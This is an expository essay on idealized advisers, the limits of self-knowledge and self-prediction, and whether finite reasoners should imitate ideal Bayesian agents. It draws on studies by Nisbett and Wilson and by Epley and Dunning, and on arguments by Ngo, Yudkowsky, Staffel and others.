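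Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might look at your limited life and conclude that you would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after a severe brain injury. The article admits that the parliament may not solve this, but argues more generally that an imperfect adviser can still be useful evidence about what is good for you. A theory that defines your good as whatever the adviser wants has to be right in every case, while someone who only consults the adviser can ignore its absurd advice.

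Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, is sympathetic to the idea that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, but finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. We could idealise a person by giving him more facts, a longer life or a much larger mind, and the resulting selves might value different things. If he asks his ideal self which procedure to use, he must already have chosen one. Carlsmith imagines a vastly expanded version of himself whose favourite world he can't understand as he is now, and compares it with a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies himself, so they seem the safer choice. He concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, and have to help create it.

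A defender can reply that people often improve their judgement in small steps. They sleep on a decision or check a fact, and they have good reason to trust the version of themselves who has done so. Each step can help them choose the next. This works for a while, but it supports deferring to yourself tomorrow morning much better than deferring to yourself after a billion years.

These problems would matter less if every ideal self gave the same advice. Smith once argued that all fully rational people would end up with the same basic desires. Overton doubted this, because many different sets of desires could be equally coherent and unified. Smith now accepts that his old argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each bring their beliefs and desires into harmony, one as a utilitarian and the other as a contractualist. Deciding which of them is ideal would require deciding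 which started from credible premises, and he found no way to do that without assuming the answer. He now argues that all ideal agents would want other people to be able to pursue their own aims and would not want to interfere. Even if that is right, it leaves most of a person's desires open.

So the idea of a single ideal self looks doubtful for large questions, such as which career would be best for someone. That doubt matters much less on the squash court, where almost any adviser would tell the player to leave.

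### How well people know their own reasons

The player also has to know himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* recounts Smith's example of a vain man who goes to a certain shop because it has a mirror, without realizing that this is why. If someone asks him why he shops there, he might sincerely mention the prices.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collects evidence that such mistakes are common. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to prefer those further to the right. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

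These percentages amount to only 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. If position made no difference, counts this uneven would occur between 1% and 2% of the time. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of a position effect, though not overwhelming on its own.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they often rely on a general theory about plausible causes. An onlooker can use the same theory. In several of the experiments, people who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it.

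Critics argued that the test was unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that participants in such experiments usually experience only one condition, while the experimenter compares several. A shopper who makes one choice can't observe a pattern that appears only in the totals. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position probably affected choices indirectly. If people examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair, they might have reported their comparisons accurately without knowing that the order mattered.

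A later experiment avoids some of these objections. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for the choice, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

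In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped people recall in detail how they had made their choice. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. So people may have more access to their own decisions than they normally use, at least soon after making them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon similarly argued in 1980 that people's reports are much more reliable when they describe their thoughts during a task than when they later try to explain them.

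### How well people predict what they will do

The squash player only needs to know what he will do next, not why he is angry. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested predictions of this kind in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000). About five weeks before a charity sold daffodils at Cornell University, they asked students whether they would buy at least one, and how many of their fellow students would. Of the students, 83% predicted they would buy one, and on average they expected 56% of the others to. Afterwards, 43% reported that they had.

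Another of the studies rules out the explanation that some students forgot or never passed a stall. In it, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to charity. People predicted that they would give $2.44 on average and that others would give $1.83, but the actual average was $1.53. When people learned from Epley and Dunning how much a few others had given, they revised their predictions about their peers but hardly changed those about themselves.

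The students were therefore less accurate about themselves than about strangers. In a second paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning separated two kinds of accuracy. People overestimated how likely they were to do something admirable, but their self-predictions were better than other people's predictions at distinguishing those who would do it from those who wouldn't.

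Both findings can be true at once. Suppose 100 people predict whether they will give, and 80 say they will. If 38 of those 80 give and 2 of the other 20 do, the predictions are far too optimistic, since only 40 people give. But someone who says yes is still nearly five times as likely to give as someone who says no.

This suggests that someone trying to predict his adviser can start from how often people in his situation do the thing in question, then adjust for what he knows about himself. A squash player who has lost his temper after three of his last ten defeats should give that record more weight than his feeling that he is calm this time. Neither of Epley and Dunning's papers is about anger, though, so the size of the error in their studies may be a poor guide to the size of his.

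### Bad advice from an ideal Bayesian

A finite reasoner can also go wrong by copying an ideal agent's way of thinking. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo (2020) criticises the view that the ideal Bayesian agent is a standard that should shape how we think about less capable minds. He does not object to Bayesian statistics. He imagines a dialogue in which an agnostic takes the advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian literally, and a Bayesian has to keep stopping her.

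An ideal Bayesian has already taken account of everything it has observed, so it never changes its mind because of something it has known for years. One of her suggestions is to copy it by ignoring her own past observations. The Bayesian answers that this makes sense only for someone who has already worked out everything those observations imply.

The history of physics shows how bad the advice would be. Astronomers had known for decades about the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit when Einstein calculated in 1915 that his new theory accounted for it. The philosopher Clark Glymour used this case in 1980 to raise the problem of old evidence. If an agent is already certain of some evidence, conditioning on it changes nothing, since P(theory | evidence) equals P(theory) when P(evidence) is 1.

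A finite physicist could still learn something from the calculation. Suppose that she gives the theory a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, she is sure that it will give the right figure for Mercury, and if it is false, she thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will. When she sees the result, her credence should become

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

A logically omniscient agent would have known from the start what the theory implied, so it would have had nothing to update on. If the physicist imitated it by not updating, she would stay at 10%.

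The agnostic then asks whether she should consider as many hypotheses as she can, including that she lives in a simulation or that a demon is deceiving her. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, but only because thinking takes it no time or effort. A doctor who spent a minute on each of 10,000 rare diseases would need a week without sleep for one patient. As Thorstad argues, more effort usually makes a judgement more accurate, but beyond some point the improvement is too small to justify the effort. He adds that simple rules are sometimes more accurate than complicated ones, even when effort is no concern, because a complicated rule can fit chance patterns in the data.

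In another of the dialogue's examples, people benefit from writing down predictions in advance, because hindsight makes almost any result look like what they expected. This wouldn't help an ideal Bayesian, which will interpret the results correctly whenever they arrive. People may also be unsure what they saw, like Chloe with her clock, whereas an ideal Bayesian is certain of the evidence it conditions on.

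Ngo's deeper objection is that the ideal agent may not be doing a better version of what we do. He imagines a machine with an enormous table that lists the best action for every possible series of inputs over the next million years. It would behave perfectly by looking up each answer, but studying it would teach us nothing about reasoning. An agent with a Solomonoff prior also gets the right answers, but by running through every computable universe. Ngo thinks we should justify useful habits, such as starting from base rates and updating often, on their own merits rather than by appeal to the ideal agent.

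### Bayes' rule as a law

Yudkowsky defends a different use of the ideal, as a standard for judging methods. He accepts that people can't compute the Bayesian answer, but holds that whatever method they use instead, "both its failures and successes will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory". *Toolbox-Thinking and Law-Thinking* (2018) distinguishes tools, which we use when they suit a job, from laws, which apply whether or not we can use them. On this view, Bayes' rule is a law, and it applies even when we have excellent reasons to use a method that looks nothing like it.

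A commenter on Ngo's post compares the ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with the highest efficiency that the laws of physics allow. If an engine takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂, both in kelvin, this maximum efficiency is 1 − T₂/T₁. For 900 and 300 kelvin, it is two thirds. An engineer whose real engine reaches 35% at these temperatures knows that it achieves about half of the maximum, and that 80% is impossible.

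But she shouldn't try to build the Carnot engine. It has to run infinitely slowly to reach its full efficiency, so it delivers no power. Similarly, a doctor who tried to consider every hypothesis would never treat anybody.

Another commenter reports that the law helped him find a fault in a large company's spelling checker. The program in effect combined a prior with evidence, although its current maintainers didn't know this. When he reconstructed the mathematics, he saw that two exponents he expected to be equal were different. He found that the team had tested the program partly on the same data the team had used to fit the exponents. Correcting this improved the program. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how someone can use the ideal to inspect a method without attempting the ideal calculation.

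Ngo and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than they first seem to. The agnostic's suggestions are bad methods, and someone who treats Bayes' rule as a law can reject them all. But Ngo and Yudkowsky still disagree about how much the law explains. Ngo can point out that we could score a doctor's forecasts against what happened without mentioning an ideal agent. Yudkowsky can answer that the theory explains why some ways of scoring are better than others, and why a method that does well on one set of patients might fail on another.

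### Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

Using the ideal as a measure and trying to get closer to it one step at a time can fail. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, shows that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others may make things worse. Joshua DiPaolo's *Second Best Epistemology* (2019) applies the idea to belief.

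A doctor with two faults illustrates the problem. She reacts too weakly to evidence, so a positive test makes her multiply the odds of illness by 4, when the right factor is 18. She also treats a second reading of the same test strip as a separate test. After reading one positive strip twice, she multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 4 twice, which gives a credence of about 14%. The right answer is about 15%. If she corrects only the first fault, her credence rises to 77%, which is much further from the right answer.

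DiPaolo argues that people who know they are imperfect are subject to different norms from ideal agents. In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust gives an example based on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and about 80% of participants judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who discovers that she makes this mistake might reasonably start asking other people to check her probability judgements, which an ideal agent would have no reason to do.

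Thorstad goes further and argues that some incoherent beliefs are by-products of the best methods available to a finite mind. To avoid them, people would have to use slower methods that aren't worth the effort.

### When coming closer to coherence pays

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that people can gain by becoming less incoherent, even if they don't become fully coherent, but that it matters how they do it. The gain is guaranteed if they move straight towards the nearest coherent set of credences.

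For the person with 60% credence in rain and 60% in no rain, the nearest coherent credences are 50% and 50%. If she moves halfway there, to 55% and 55%, her certain loss on the two tickets falls from 20 cents to 10. Her squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains.

Suppose she moves instead to 80% for rain and 25% for no rain. These add up to 105%, so she is closer to coherence than before, and her certain loss is only 5 cents. But if it stays dry, her squared error will be about 1.2, more than twice what it was. So the advice to become more coherent is incomplete. It becomes reliable if she knows what the nearest coherent credences are, which is easy to work out for two propositions but may be very hard for thousands.

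Daoust raises a further difficulty with measuring distance from the ideal. To be fair, we should compare a person with an ideal agent who has the same evidence. If you don't know how a coin landed, your ideal counterpart shouldn't know either. But the person who made the mistake about Linda knows that she has broken a rule of rationality. An ideal agent can't know this about itself, because it isn't true. It might have misleading evidence that it is irrational, as Elga's pilot did, but that isn't the same as knowing. The person who made the mistake therefore has no ideal counterpart with the same knowledge from which we could measure her distance.

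Daoust considers applying the approximation idea only to requirements that don't depend on what the person knows, such as coherence. He finds this too narrow, because most Bayesian requirements depend on evidence. Smith's distinction offers another response, at least for some purposes. The squash player's adviser doesn't have to be angry to know that the player is. In the same way, an adviser can know that a doctor counts one test strip twice without doing so itself, and can recommend a remedy it would never need.

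The doctor still has to work out what that remedy is, and her impression of her faults may be as unreliable as the students' predictions about the daffodils. But she could look up the last hundred patients she thought were about 77% likely to be ill. If only 15 of them were ill, she would have good reason to check how she combines her test results before trying to react more strongly to each one.
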